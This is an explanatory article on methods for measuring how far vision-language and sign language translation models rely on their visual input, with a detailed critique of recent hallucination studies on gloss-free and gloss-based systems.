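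The results of Voita and colleagues also suggest that a model need not neglect its source to be coherent. Their models all performed the same task and received the same kind of unrelated opening, but how much they used the source depended on their training. This evidence is indirect because the comparison measured influence, not whether the continuations were coherent or correct.

The reply works well for harmless phrases but poorly for direct contradictions, which largely determine the words that follow. For contradictions, it is fairer to check whether the model gets the rest of the forecast right, such as the wind on the coast, and to record separately whether it retracts the false statement.

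Wrong openings also occur without being forced. If a model misreads the first sign and writes the wrong word, it has to continue the translation from that word.

### Which models allow the test?

With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, an experimenter can insert any opening, read the probability of every token and cut off the visual input. Companies that offer closed models decide which of these a user can do.

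Anthropic used to let developers prefill an answer by supplying its first words. The model continued from where that text stopped, as Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explained. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, its newest models return an error when an answer is prefilled, and developers should instead use the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for a conversation.

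An instruction to begin with certain words is a different test, because the words then come from someone else. The model can refuse or comment on them, and the result depends on its obedience as well as its grounding. These two models also always have reasoning switched on. Even if prefilling were possible, an opening placed after the reasoning could follow a passage in which the model had already described the video correctly. (Placing errors in the reasoning itself is a separate experiment.)

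OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, lists no setting that fixes the first words of an answer. The closest setting is a bias that makes chosen tokens more likely, up to the point where the model writes nothing else. But the bias applies to the whole answer, so it cannot force the first word without also affecting the rest.

The same page describes an option that returns the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though not for every model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave this option out whenever reasoning is on. They can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can't use the option with those two models.

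A list of 20 tokens can also be too short, because a token missing from it could still have a probability of up to 1 in 21, or 4.8%. In the rain and snow example, a reader who goes by the text alone gives "snow" 4% after the false opening, so "snow", the word that matters most, could be missing from the list.

Google introduced token probabilities for its Gemini models on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A developer, J_Kvt, later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. A reply on Google's developer forum confirmed that the omission was intentional for all 3.X models.

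## How is reliance on the visual input put into numbers?

Researchers measure how much a model relies on an image or video by comparing its output on the real input with its output on a counterfactual one, such as no image, noise or a video of a different sentence. The simplest measure compares only task scores, while the most informative compares the probabilities of every possible next word.

### Score drop

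score drop = score with the real input − score with the counterfactual input

This measure requires correct answers or reference translations but not the model's probabilities, so it also works for closed models. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models questions from existing benchmarks, with and without the images. The models answered 40% to 69% correctly with the images and 5% to 9% without them, so they clearly needed the images.

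A small drop is harder to interpret, because the questions may be easy to guess, as in weather forecasts, or the model's score may already be low with the image. Singla and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write harder questions from the images alone. The weakest model, Phi-4 Multimodal, got 10% of these right with the image, so its score couldn't drop by more than 10 points, however much it relied on the image. Human reviewers corrected 43% of the reference answers to these questions; the errors would otherwise have distorted the scores.

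The drop measures different things for different counterfactual inputs. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 105 questions about videos of colliding objects. The model scored 37% with the frames in order, 40% with the frames shuffled and 17% with no frames. It therefore used the frames, but there is no sign that it used their order. With so few questions, each of the two higher scores is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the test could have missed a modest effect of order.

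Gains and losses can also cancel out. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right on clean video, and damaging the video turns 15 right answers into wrong ones and 15 wrong answers into right ones. The score is still 60%, although 30 answers changed. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* avoids this by counting only the questions that the model got right on the original video. In this example, the model still gets 45 of those 60 right, or 75%.

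### Answer-change rate

change rate = items whose answer differs between the two inputs ÷ all items

Researchers can apply this measure to any collection of videos because they don't need to know the correct answers. However, it counts a change from wrong to right the same as one from right to wrong. And if the video and the text favour the same word, an unchanged answer doesn't show which one the model followed.

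Models that choose their words by random sampling can give different answers to the same input. The experimenter can measure this variation by running the clean video twice. If 12% of answers differ between those two runs and 30% differ between a clean run and a run without the video, only the additional 18 percentage points are evidence that the video affects the answers.

When answers are free text, the experimenter also has to decide what counts as a different answer, since "snow in the north" and "the north will get snow" mean the same thing. *VideoHEDGE* (2026) describes a hallucination detection method that samples several answers about a clean video and noisy copies of it, then groups the answers by meaning. With such groups, an answer counts as changed only if it falls in a different group.

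### Log-probability margin

An answer can stay the same while the model becomes much less sure of it. The log-probability margin captures this for a single word:

margin = ln p(word | real input, prompt, earlier words) − ln p(word | counterfactual input, prompt, earlier words)

The earlier words must be identical in both runs, so the experimenter gives the counterfactual run the words the model wrote with the real video. In the rain and snow example, "snow" has a probability of 20% from the text alone and 92.6% with the clear video. The margin is ln 0.926 − ln 0.2 = 1.53, so the video made "snow" 4.6 times as likely. A margin of zero means the video did not change the word's probability, and a negative margin means the video made the word less likely.

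Hamidullah and colleagues use two counterfactuals, no video and a mismatched video, and subtract the higher of the two log-probabilities from the word's log-probability with the real video. A word therefore gets a high margin only if it is much less likely under both counterfactuals than with the real video. If the model gives "snow" a probability of 70% with the mismatched video, the word's margin falls from 1.53 to ln(0.926 ÷ 0.7) = 0.28. This penalty is sensible if the model writes "snow" whatever the video. But if the mismatched video also contains a forecast of snow, even a well-grounded word gets a low margin. Hamidullah and colleagues combine the margin with other signals in a single reliability score.

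The margin is also small for any word that was already likely. If a video raises a word from 90% to 99%, the margin is only 0.10, although its odds rise elevenfold, from 9:1 to 99:1. Comparing log-odds instead of log-probabilities avoids this problem. For "snow", the change is ln 12.5 − ln 0.25 = ln 50, or 3.91, which equals the strength of the video evidence in the example.

Neither version measures correctness, since a misread sign can also produce a large margin.

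### KL divergence

The KL divergence compares the whole distribution over next words. If P is the distribution with the real input and Q the one with the counterfactual input,

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all words w of P(w) × ln[P(w) ÷ Q(w)]

The logarithm in this formula is the margin of the word w, so the KL divergence is the average margin of all words, weighted by their probabilities with the real input.

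| Word | Without video (Q) | With clear video (P) | Margin | P × margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.200 | 0.926 | 1.53 | 1.42 |
| Rain | 0.800 | 0.074 | −2.38 | −0.18 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 1.24 |

With more than two candidate words, the KL divergence can detect changes that a single margin misses. Suppose "snow" has a probability of 50% with and without the video, while the video lowers "rain" from 45% to 5% and raises "hail" from 5% to 45%. The margin for "snow" is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.45 × ln 9 − 0.05 × ln 9 = 0.88.

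*Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches by using each to choose which words a model should learn from during training. Average scores on eight benchmarks were 57.5% for models trained with the KL divergence, 55.0% for those trained with neither, and 50.3% for those trained with the drop in the chosen word's probability, which is closely related to the margin. This suggests that the probabilities of the other words carry useful information, although a measure that works well for choosing training words may not be the best measure of grounding.

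The KL divergence was high for only a small fraction of words, mostly numbers, geometric terms and logical operators. An average over a whole answer can therefore hide a few words that depend strongly on the image.

The KL divergence requires a second run of the model and the probabilities of all words, but closed models return probabilities for at most a short list of words. *PEAR* (2026) uses an estimate that needs only the probability of the generated word in each run. The usual formula is r − 1 − ln r, where r is the probability without the image divided by the probability with it. This gives 0.75 for "snow" and 7.42 for "rain", and their average, weighted by the words' probabilities with the video, is again 1.24. The estimate for a single word is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the image made the word more or less likely.

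*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) interprets the KL divergence as the information that the image adds about the next word. This is strictly true only if Q is the average of the model's predictions over all the images that could have come with the text, and a blank or noisy image doesn't necessarily produce that average. For example, a black video can inflate the divergence because the model may start to describe the dark screen.

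The result also depends on which distribution comes first. Swapping P and Q changes it from 1.24 to 1.60. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) instead uses the Hellinger distance, which is the same in either order and always lies between 0 and 1. In the example, this distance is 0.57.

### ViSiP-Bench

ViSiP-Bench, the benchmark from *Seeing is Believing*, counts how often a model repeats its own wrong answer after seeing the image and measures changes in log-odds. It has 4,500 image-question pairs, each with four answer options. The paper found that models could correctly answer more than 15% of the questions in earlier benchmarks without an image. Some of those questions gave a hint, such as "What is unusual about the color of the rose in this image?" In other cases the model made a lucky guess or expected the unusual answer, as when one small model expected dolphins to be pink. Text-only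 answers from different models agreed less than 80% of the time, so a single list of expected answers wouldn't fit them all.

To create the new questions, Claude Opus 4.7 listed 1,200 common expectations in six categories and three rare but real exceptions to each. The researchers looked for photographs of these exceptions and generated images where they found too few. In one image, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114, and the question is what he wrote. Two reviewers checked each item, and a third settled disagreements.

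The "blank" condition in *Seeing is Believing* gives the model no image at all, not even a blank one. The prompt still begins "In this picture" and asks for a best guess if the model can't see an image. The results of Asadi and colleagues suggest that the measured prior depends partly on this wording.

The share of its wrong answers that the model repeats is the prior adherence rate:

prior adherence rate = answers repeated after seeing the image ÷ answers that were wrong without the image

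The visual information gain is the change in the log-odds of the correct answer:

visual information gain = ln[p(correct | image) ÷ (1 − p(correct | image))] − ln[p(correct | no image) ÷ (1 − p(correct | no image))]

A tiny constant in the original formula prevents division by zero. The gain requires probabilities, so the researchers calculated it only for the 21 open-weight models, not the three closed ones. The table shows some of the results. The columns for repeated, correct and other wrong answers add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

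| Model | Repeated its wrong answer | Correct | Other wrong answer | Average information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 69.9% | 4.1% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 28.6% | 68.0% | 3.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% | 65.9% | 3.7% | – |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.0% | 63.0% | 7.0% | 10.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | 37.0% | 61.3% | 1.8% | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 51.1% | 40.5% | 8.4% | 7.9 |
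| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.2% | 39.4% | 9.4% | 5.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 72.1% | 21.5% | 6.4% | 2.8 |

Across all 24 models, 81% to 95% of the wrong answers given with the image matched the answer given without it. If the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, the figure would have been about 33%. This is strong evidence that the errors follow the prior, but it doesn't show why, since a model that couldn't read the boy's handwriting would also repeat 114.

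The overall results of *Seeing is Believing* suggest that larger models reliably adhere less to their priors, although the paper concludes that they don't. Within the six open-weight families, adherence fell in 14 of the 15 steps from one model size to the next and rose by only 0.15 points in the other. Even the best model, however, repeated its wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

The information gain can be high even when the model still answers wrongly. If the image raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.001% to 10%, the gain is 9.3, but another option is still far more likely. A model that initially gives a wrong answer a very high probability also has more room for a large gain. This may be why InternVL3-78B has a higher average gain than InternVL3.5-38B but fewer correct answers. Averages also hide differences between questions. In larger models, the share of questions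 with a high gain grew, but the share with a low gain didn't shrink accordingly.

Adherence was highest for scientific and mathematical expectations in every model and usually lowest for physical properties. The exact rates by category are less certain, because no single set of category sizes makes them average to the overall rates for both GPT-5.5 and InternVL3.5-2B.

The researchers also tried to reduce Qwen3-VL-8B's adherence rate, which started at 42.7%. Telling the model to focus on the image lowered the rate to 40.6%, while asking it to reason step by step raised the rate to 47.7%. Training it on sentences about rare but real exceptions to its strongest expectations lowered the rate to 35.1% and left its scores on four other benchmarks nearly unchanged.

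### Attention to the image

In each layer of a language model, every token collects information from earlier tokens in proportions set by attention weights, which add up to 1. Researchers can add up the weights on the visual tokens to measure reliance on the image. This takes a single run and no counterfactual input, but a high total doesn't prove that the image affected the answer.

A token's influence depends on its content as well as its attention weight. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found visual tokens, mostly in the background, that receive high attention whatever word the model is processing. Blocking attention to these tokens barely changed performance, while blocking attention to the same number of random visual tokens lowered it significantly.

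The model may also attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that the deeper layers attended more to the relevant part of the image than to the rest, even when the answer was wrong.

In *CausalPrune*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical explanation for misleading attention. In their example, a model is asked the colour of a car on a beach. Cars and beaches often appear together in training images, so the model may attend to the sand even though it has no bearing on the car's colour. Under the assumptions of their causal model, such correlations make attention a biased estimate of a token's effect on the output. They define this effect by intervention, as the change in the output when a neutral token replaces the original.

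Low attention doesn't prove that the image is unused either. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) asked models to name the fruit in a picture. LLaVA-OneVision-7B was right 65% of the time. When the researchers blocked its direct attention to the image as it named the fruit, accuracy fell to 33%. When they also stopped the tokens between the image and the answer from passing on image information, accuracy fell to 15%. So part of the visual information had reached the answer indirectly, through those tokens. The remaining correct answers came partly from guessing common fruits, such as apples and bananas.

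Attention can still suggest where to intervene, but in the same experiment only blocking the image showed which attention mattered. Attention to the image peaked at the name of the fruit, and blocking the image during the preceding words, "The fruit in the image is", did no harm.

### Combining damage with a wrong opening

To find out how damage to the video and a forced wrong opening interact, an experimenter can have the model translate every video under four conditions. Here are invented error rates for such an experiment:

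| | No forced opening | Forced wrong opening |
|---|---|---|
| Clean video | 10% | 20% |
| Degraded video | 25% | 60% |

Degradation adds 15 points without the opening and 40 points with it. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = 60 − 25 − 20 + 10 = 25 percentage points

A positive interaction means that the wrong opening does more harm when the video is degraded. One would expect this if the model had been using the clean video to correct for the wrong opening.

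If the interaction is zero, the separate harms add up, which here would give 35% errors in the last cell. This doesn't prove good grounding, because a model that ignores the video completely would also have an interaction of zero. Such a model could have error rates of 40% without the opening and 70% with it, whatever the state of the video.

A negative interaction means that the combined harm is smaller than the sum of the separate harms. The two manipulations may cause errors in the same sentences, or the error rate may have reached its maximum. If the error rate were 10% with neither manipulation, 70% with degraded video alone and 60% with the wrong opening alone, even a rate of 100% with both would give an interaction of −20 points.

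A positive interaction isn't necessarily a fault, since a careful reader also relies more on text when the video is poor. Its size also depends on whether errors are measured as percentages or odds. In the example, degradation triples the odds of an error without the opening, from 1:9 to 1:3. If it also tripled them with the opening, from 1:4 to 3:4, the error rate with both degradation and the opening would be 43% and the interaction 8 points. The actual odds with the opening rise sixfold, to 3:2. So about 8 of the 25 points would appear even if degradation had the same effect on the odds with and without the opening, and the other 17 come from its larger effect with the opening.

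*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* uses a similar design, combining real, blank and noise videos with neutral and biased prompts for one model. But it puts the misleading text in the prompt rather than in the model's answer, and it measures attention and KL divergence rather than error rates.

All four cells must use the same sentences, with the same damaged copy of each video and the same opening where those apply. Otherwise, differences in difficulty can look like an interaction. If the sentences in the last cell were harder, with 25% errors under clean conditions instead of 10%, that alone could add 15 points to the apparent interaction.

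Using the same sentences also usually makes the estimate more precise. With 100 different sentences in each cell, the interaction of 25 points would have a 95% margin of error of about 16 points. When the sentences are the same, a sentence that is hard to translate tends to be hard in every cell, so much of that difficulty cancels out.

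## What did the tests find in sign language translation?

Hamidullah and colleagues' main conclusion is that gloss-free sign language translation systems hallucinate more than gloss-based ones because they make less use of the video. They tested a gloss-free system, SpaMo, and a gloss-based one, TwoStream-SLT, on the German weather forecasts of PHOENIX-2014T and on CSL-Daily, which covers everyday topics in Chinese Sign Language. As far as they know, nobody had investigated hallucination in sign language translation before their study, which they first posted in October 2025 and revised in January 2026.

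### Training with and without glosses

A gloss is a written label for a single sign. Glosses follow the order of the signs, so a forecast of snow in the north might be glossed as NORTH SNOW. A gloss-based system trains on both the glosses and the finished sentence, so it gets direct feedback on whether it recognized the signs. A gloss-free system gets only the video and the sentence. As Hu, He and colleagues explain in *VTaMo* (2026), it has to work out which part of the video belongs to which word, although the signs often come in a different order and many words have no sign at all. It can also reduce its training error without matching signs to words, by learning which weather phrases are common. Newer systems tend to be gloss-free because glosses are expensive to produce and most large datasets lack them.

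SpaMo and TwoStream-SLT differ in more than their use of glosses. SpaMo generates text with the language model T5 and splits words into pieces, while TwoStream-SLT uses mBART and produces mostly whole words. TwoStream-SLT tracks points on the signer's body as well as processing the video. Any difference in their results could therefore come from something other than the glosses. To isolate the effect of glosses, researchers would have to train the same network twice, once with glosses and once without.

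### The reliability score

To measure how much a translation relies on the video, Hamidullah and colleagues run the model three times on the same words, with the real video, with no video and with a mismatched video. They then compute two kinds of signal for each token. The first kind describes changes inside the model and consists of the attention to the video and the angle by which the model's hidden state turns when the video is absent. The hidden state is the vector from which the model computes the next token. The second kind describes changes in the token's probability and includes the log-probability margin.

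A formula then combines the signals into a reliability score between 0 and 1:

r = σ(weighted sum of internal changes + weighted sum of probability changes + constant)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Hamidullah and colleagues fit the weights so that the score predicts the sentence's adapted CHAIR score as well as possible. Reliability is therefore a prediction of CHAIR that uses signals about the video, not a direct measure of how grounded a word is.

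The log-probability margin received the largest positive weight, and the turn of the hidden state received a small negative one. The margin partly reflects the model's confidence. If a word has a probability of 10% in both counterfactual runs, its margin is 2.2 when its probability with the real video is 90%, but 1.1 when that probability is 30%. An optional signal is the word's probability with the real video, which is also one of the text-only baselines.

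To score a whole sentence, they usually average the lowest 10% of its token scores, rounding up the number of tokens. For a sentence of 12 tokens, about the average length of a PHOENIX-2014T reference, that means averaging the two lowest scores. These may well belong to function words, which needn't come from the video. Slides by Hamidullah and colleagues for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, show a system that turned "I think the same about you" into "I am hoping you are the same". The lowest score, 0.21, went to "am", while the two tokens of the invented word "hoping" got 0.24 and 0.26.

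### What counts as a hallucination here

The adapted CHAIR score compares the output only with the reference translation, although a footnote in the paper describes it as a comparison with the visual content. Nobody checked the output against the video. *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*, which Hamidullah co-wrote, starts from the same weakness in BLEU and similar scores, which are computed only from text.

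The paper's sample translations show what CHAIR counts as hallucination. In one reference, conditions may become "gefährlich glatt" (dangerously slippery). TwoStream-SLT wrote "erhöhte glättegefahr" (an increased danger of ice), which Hamidullah and colleagues accept as adequate, but CHAIR counts "glättegefahr" as hallucinated. Another reference has a weak to moderate wind from the southeast. TwoStream-SLT left out the direction, while SpaMo wrote "north to northeast". CHAIR penalized only SpaMo's guess. That is the right choice for a measure of hallucination, but it means that a translation with large omissions can still get a low hallucination score.

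### Does the score beat text-only signals?

Hamidullah and colleagues label a translation as hallucinated if its CHAIR score is above zero, so a single content word that isn't in the reference is enough. They compare the reliability score with three signals that need no counterfactual run: the model's confidence in its words, its perplexity (how improbable its output is under its own predictions) and its entropy (how widely it spreads probability over possible next words). The table gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated translation gets a riskier score than a randomly chosen clean one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

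| Signal | Gloss-based, CSL-Daily | Gloss-based, PHOENIX | Gloss-free, CSL-Daily | Gloss-free, PHOENIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.803 | 0.827 | 0.951 | 0.918 |
| Best text-only signal | 0.729 | 0.639 | 0.958 | 0.926 |
| Both kinds combined | 0.865 | 0.899 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

Reliability was clearly better than the text-only signals for the gloss-based system and slightly worse for the gloss-free one. This doesn't fit Hamidullah and colleagues' argument that checking the video is most important for gloss-free systems. The combination was best in all four cases, but for SpaMo it beat the best text-only signal by only 0.005 and 0.014.

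They also describe SpaMo as overconfident, with high probabilities on words that the video hardly affects. Yet its confidence alone separated hallucinated from clean translations with an AUC of 0.953 on CSL-Daily. A model's confidence can be too high overall and still be lower where it is wrong. But the high AUC makes it less likely that SpaMo's hallucinations are mostly confident guesses that only a comparison with the video could reveal.

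The headline accuracy of 97% is weak evidence that the reliability score detects hallucinations, because almost every translation of CSL-Daily counts as hallucinated. The paper's figures imply this through average precision, which is high whenever positives are common, even if the ranking is poor. For the gloss-based system on CSL-Daily, perplexity had an AUC of 0.609 and an average precision of 0.980, which is possible only if about 96% or more of the translations are labeled hallucinated. A program that flagged every sentence would then be about as accurate as the reliability score, which reached 96.3%. The same calculation for SpaMo, the source of the 97%, gives a share of at least 95%.

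Predicting the level of CHAIR is harder and more useful than predicting whether it is above zero. The measure here is rank correlation, which runs from 1 (two lists in the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order). For SpaMo on CSL-Daily, reliability had a rank correlation of −0.68 with CHAIR, and entropy did slightly better at −0.70. (The 0.72 in the paper's introduction matches the figure after fitting a curve from reliability to CHAIR.) For TwoStream-SLT, reliability reached −0.43 and −0.40 on the two datasets, while the best text-only results were −0.27 and −0.31.

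The −0.43 comes from averaging all tokens of the sentence. The usual average over the lowest 10% of tokens was only −0.24. The main results table uses the all-token average for this system on CSL-Daily and mostly the lowest-10% average elsewhere, which makes reliability look somewhat stronger than it would if one rule were used throughout.

### Does reliability fall as the damage grows?

Hamidullah and colleagues added noise to the CSL-Daily features. They report BLEU, BLEU-1 and chrF2, a score based on shared character sequences that gives more weight to covering the reference than to avoiding extra text.

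| Noise strength | BLEU | BLEU-1 | chrF2 | CHAIR | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 17.84 | 47.26 | 21.14 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 0.10 | 14.41 | 41.72 | 18.40 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 0.20 | 12.13 | 37.75 | 16.47 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 0.30 | 9.44 | 34.13 | 14.32 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 0.40 | 7.51 | 30.92 | 12.58 | 0.66 | 0.36 |

For PHOENIX-2014T, they dropped frames at random.

| Share of frames dropped | BLEU | BLEU-1 | chrF2 | CHAIR | Reliability |
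|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.58 | 50.92 | 45.88 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.10 | 23.49 | 51.87 | 45.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 0.20 | 22.23 | 52.87 | 43.94 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.30 | 19.95 | 51.83 | 41.40 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 0.40 | 16.80 | 50.04 | 37.38 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

The noise cut BLEU by 58%, so the translations clearly depended on the features. CHAIR rose at every step, which means the model kept writing content words and more of them were wrong. But CHAIR was 0.53 even without noise, so more than half of the content words already failed to match the reference.

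Dropping frames had less effect, as expected, because even the 40% setting almost never removes a whole sign. BLEU fell by 29%, but BLEU-1 barely changed. Shorter translations could explain this, because the words the model still wrote would be as accurate as before but would cover less of the reference. The missing frames would then mainly cause omission rather than hallucination. The tables don't include output length, which would help to test this explanation.

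Reliability does not fall steadily as either kind of damage increases. Its rank correlation with damage strength is −0.46 for noise and −0.2 for dropped frames. Five reliability values in random order would show a decline at least this strong 22% of the time for noise and 39% of the time for dropped frames. With noise, the whole fall happens in the first step, and reliability at 0.30 is as high as on any damaged input. With dropped frames, reliability is higher at 40% than at 1%. There is no row for undamaged PHOENIX videos.

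Hamidullah and colleagues write that reliability "generally decreases" and that fluctuations are to be expected, because they trained the score to rank sentences by risk, not to give calibrated values. That explains why the scores needn't match CHAIR exactly, but not why their average over a whole test set fails to fall while CHAIR rises, since the score should predict CHAIR. In their conference slides, they state without qualification that reliability "drops consistently" as the video gets worse.

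Neither table names the model. The BLEU score of 17.84 on undamaged CSL-Daily video suggests SpaMo, because Ranum and colleagues measured 28.2 for a variant of TwoStream-SLT on that dataset. The PHOENIX score of 23.58 would fit either system. The tables can't show whether damaged video harms gloss-free systems more than gloss-based ones, because each covers one unnamed model and a different kind of damage, and neither gives figures for a reduced frame rate.

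### "Am tag" and "ab den"

The forced openings provide the most vivid evidence for the paper's main conclusion. Hamidullah and colleagues present nine cases for each system and mark SpaMo as fooled in eight and TwoStream-SLT in two. They chose the cases as representative examples, so the counts aren't estimates of how often either system is fooled. The results also look different when the cases are sorted by opening.

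| Forced opening | SpaMo fooled | TwoStream-SLT fooled | Same source sentences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "am tag" ("during the day") | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | No |
| "ab den" ("from the") | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Yes |

The two systems did equally well when they translated the same sentences with the same opening, and they failed on the same two sentences. They differed only on the opening "am tag" ("during the day"), for which they had different sentences. SpaMo's three references mention the night, Thursday and the morning hours, all of which can conflict with that opening. TwoStream-SLT's three references mention no time of day, so the opening hardly contradicts them. Each of these sentences also appears twice, once with greedy search and once with beam search, so the 18 cases contain only six different sentences.

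The label "fooled" is also doubtful. In one reference translation, rain and snow in the Alps ease during the night, showers fall in the north and northeast, and it is otherwise clear. After the forced opening "am tag" ("during the day"), SpaMo wrote that rain and snow in the Alps ease, some rain still falls mainly in the east and north, and it is otherwise partly clear. Most of this is right, and the biggest mistake, day instead of night, is in the forced opening itself.

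After "ab den", SpaMo continued the same forecast with "nachmittagsstunden" ("afternoon hours"), the kind of plural noun this opening requires. Hamidullah and colleagues cite this output as one that ignores the signed content, although it again describes rain and snow easing in the Alps. They contrast it with a better translation by TwoStream-SLT, but of a different sentence, about a low-pressure system bringing snow. They marked SpaMo's translation of that sentence as not fooled. TwoStream-SLT was fooled on the Alps forecast, writing that the rain eases during the day and that elsewhere the stars come out.

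Several outputs that pass as "not fooled" are ungrammatical. TwoStream-SLT wrote "am tag tiefer luftdruck bestimmt unser wetter", which puts the verb in the wrong place, as if the sentence began after the forced words. It also continued "ab den" with "ein kräftiges tief" ("a strong low"), which can't follow it. So a system can pass as "not fooled" partly because it fails to connect its sentence to the opening. This failure may reflect a weaker language model rather than better use of the video, though one could see it as a virtue that the signed content gets through intact.

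A translation counted as "not fooled" isn't necessarily grounded in the video either. One reference translation describes a weak wind from varying directions that can be gusty in thunderstorms. TwoStream-SLT's output placed the wind at sea and in the northwest, blowing from the south to southwest, but none of these places or directions is in the reference. The tables don't show what either system writes for the same sentence without a forced opening, so it's unclear which of these errors the opening caused.

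Without forced openings, the samples in the paper don't favour one system as clearly. For "thirteen degrees with steady rain and twenty-one on the Upper Rhine", SpaMo invented temperatures for the Baltic coast and Upper Franconia. TwoStream-SLT got both temperatures and the Upper Rhine right but replaced the steady rain with "in the east", which Hamidullah and colleagues still count as semantically correct. In their general discussion, they say that SpaMo's errors are typically subtle and that omissions and hallucinated details are common in TwoStream-SLT. That is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that SpaMo, the gloss-free system, hallucinates more.

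### The symbolic proof

The paper also contains a proof that gloss-free training raises hallucination. It divides words into those for which the model uses the video weakly and all others, and makes three main assumptions:

1. Hallucination is more likely when the model uses the video weakly.
2. Weak use is more common after gloss-free training.
3. Once we know whether the use is weak, the type of training makes no further difference to hallucination.

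From these it follows that

difference in hallucination rate = (effect of weak use on hallucination) × (effect of gloss-free training on weak use)

Suppose that models hallucinate 50% of weakly grounded words and 10% of other words, and that 60% of words are weakly grounded after gloss-free training, compared with 30% after gloss-based training. The overall hallucination rates would then be 34% and 22%. The 12-point difference is the 40-point gap in hallucination rates between weakly grounded and other words, multiplied by the 30-point gap in the share of weakly grounded words (0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12).

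The derivation is correct, but its first two assumptions are the claims that need evidence. The first is also close to true by construction, because the paper suggests using a low reliability score to identify weak use of the video, and Hamidullah and colleagues trained that score to predict hallucination. The third could easily be false. If the gloss-free system has a better language model, it may guess correctly more often when it uses the video weakly. If it hallucinated 30% of weakly grounded words and 5% of others, it would hallucinate 20% of its words overall. That is less than the gloss-based system's 22%, even though the gloss-free system uses the video weakly twice as often. The slides still call the conclusion "formally proven".

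SpaMo's log-probability margins were lower than those of TwoStream-SLT on both datasets, and its hidden states turned less when the video was absent, by about 0.20 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 to 0.70. This is evidence that SpaMo's words depended less on the video. However, part of the gap in margins may come from splitting words into pieces. After "hop", the piece "ing" is likely with or without a video, so it has a low margin even in a perfectly grounded translation. Comparing whole words would remove this effect. The evidence from hidden states is weaker still, because this signal received a small negative weight as a predictor of hallucination.

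### Hidden hands and shuffled frames

Ranum and colleagues tested more systems in September 2026: five gloss-free ones and a version of TwoStream-SLT that uses only the video, without the points on the signer's body. They masked the hands, the face or both, shuffled the frames, or replaced the input with noise.

Masking the hands lowered scores surprisingly little on PHOENIX-2014T, where three of the gloss-free systems kept 80% to 83% of their BLEU-4 score. With both hands and face hidden, the gloss-free systems still scored 7.3 points on average. The differences researchers use to rank the six systems are much smaller, with only 2.5 points between the best and worst on undamaged video.

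Because BLEU-4 gives so much credit for function words, Ranum and colleagues also measured how much content gets through. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, writes multiple-choice questions about each reference translation, about nine per sentence for PHOENIX-2014T, then tries to answer them using only the system's translation. Each question has six options, including "not stated". The researchers discard questions that the model can answer without any text. In a check, a human judge chose the same answer as the model on 46 of 50 questions, and the model gave the translation more credit on the other four. Unlike BLEU-4, this test doesn't count a good synonym as an error, but its questions still come from the reference rather than the video.

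The table shows what share of its normal score on these questions a system kept. The ranges cover all six systems.

| Input | PHOENIX-2014T | CSL-Daily |
|---|---|---|
| Hands masked | 64–80% | 4–16% |
| Face masked | 62–70% | 40–68% |
| Hands and face masked | 16–35% | – |
| Frames shuffled | 20–33% | 12–45% |
| Noise only | 8–15% | 1–6% |

The same kinds of system thus depended heavily on the hands in one dataset and much less in the other. Ranum and colleagues conclude that grounding depends on what the dataset requires, and find the PHOENIX results hard to reconcile with translations grounded in the signing. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second goes further than the masking tests justify, because hiding the hands leaves other visual evidence. German signers often mouth the German word as they sign it, so the hands and face carry some of the same information. A system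 that reads both could lose either one and keep most of the content, and would fail only when it lost both, which is roughly what happened.

The body's pose can also reveal where masked hands are, as *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* (2026) notes about a similar test on an American Sign Language model. That test greys out the hands or other cues either during training or when the finished model runs. A model that has never encountered a grey patch may fail because the patch is unfamiliar, not because it lacks information, so comparing the two is useful. Ranum and colleagues applied their masks only to finished models.

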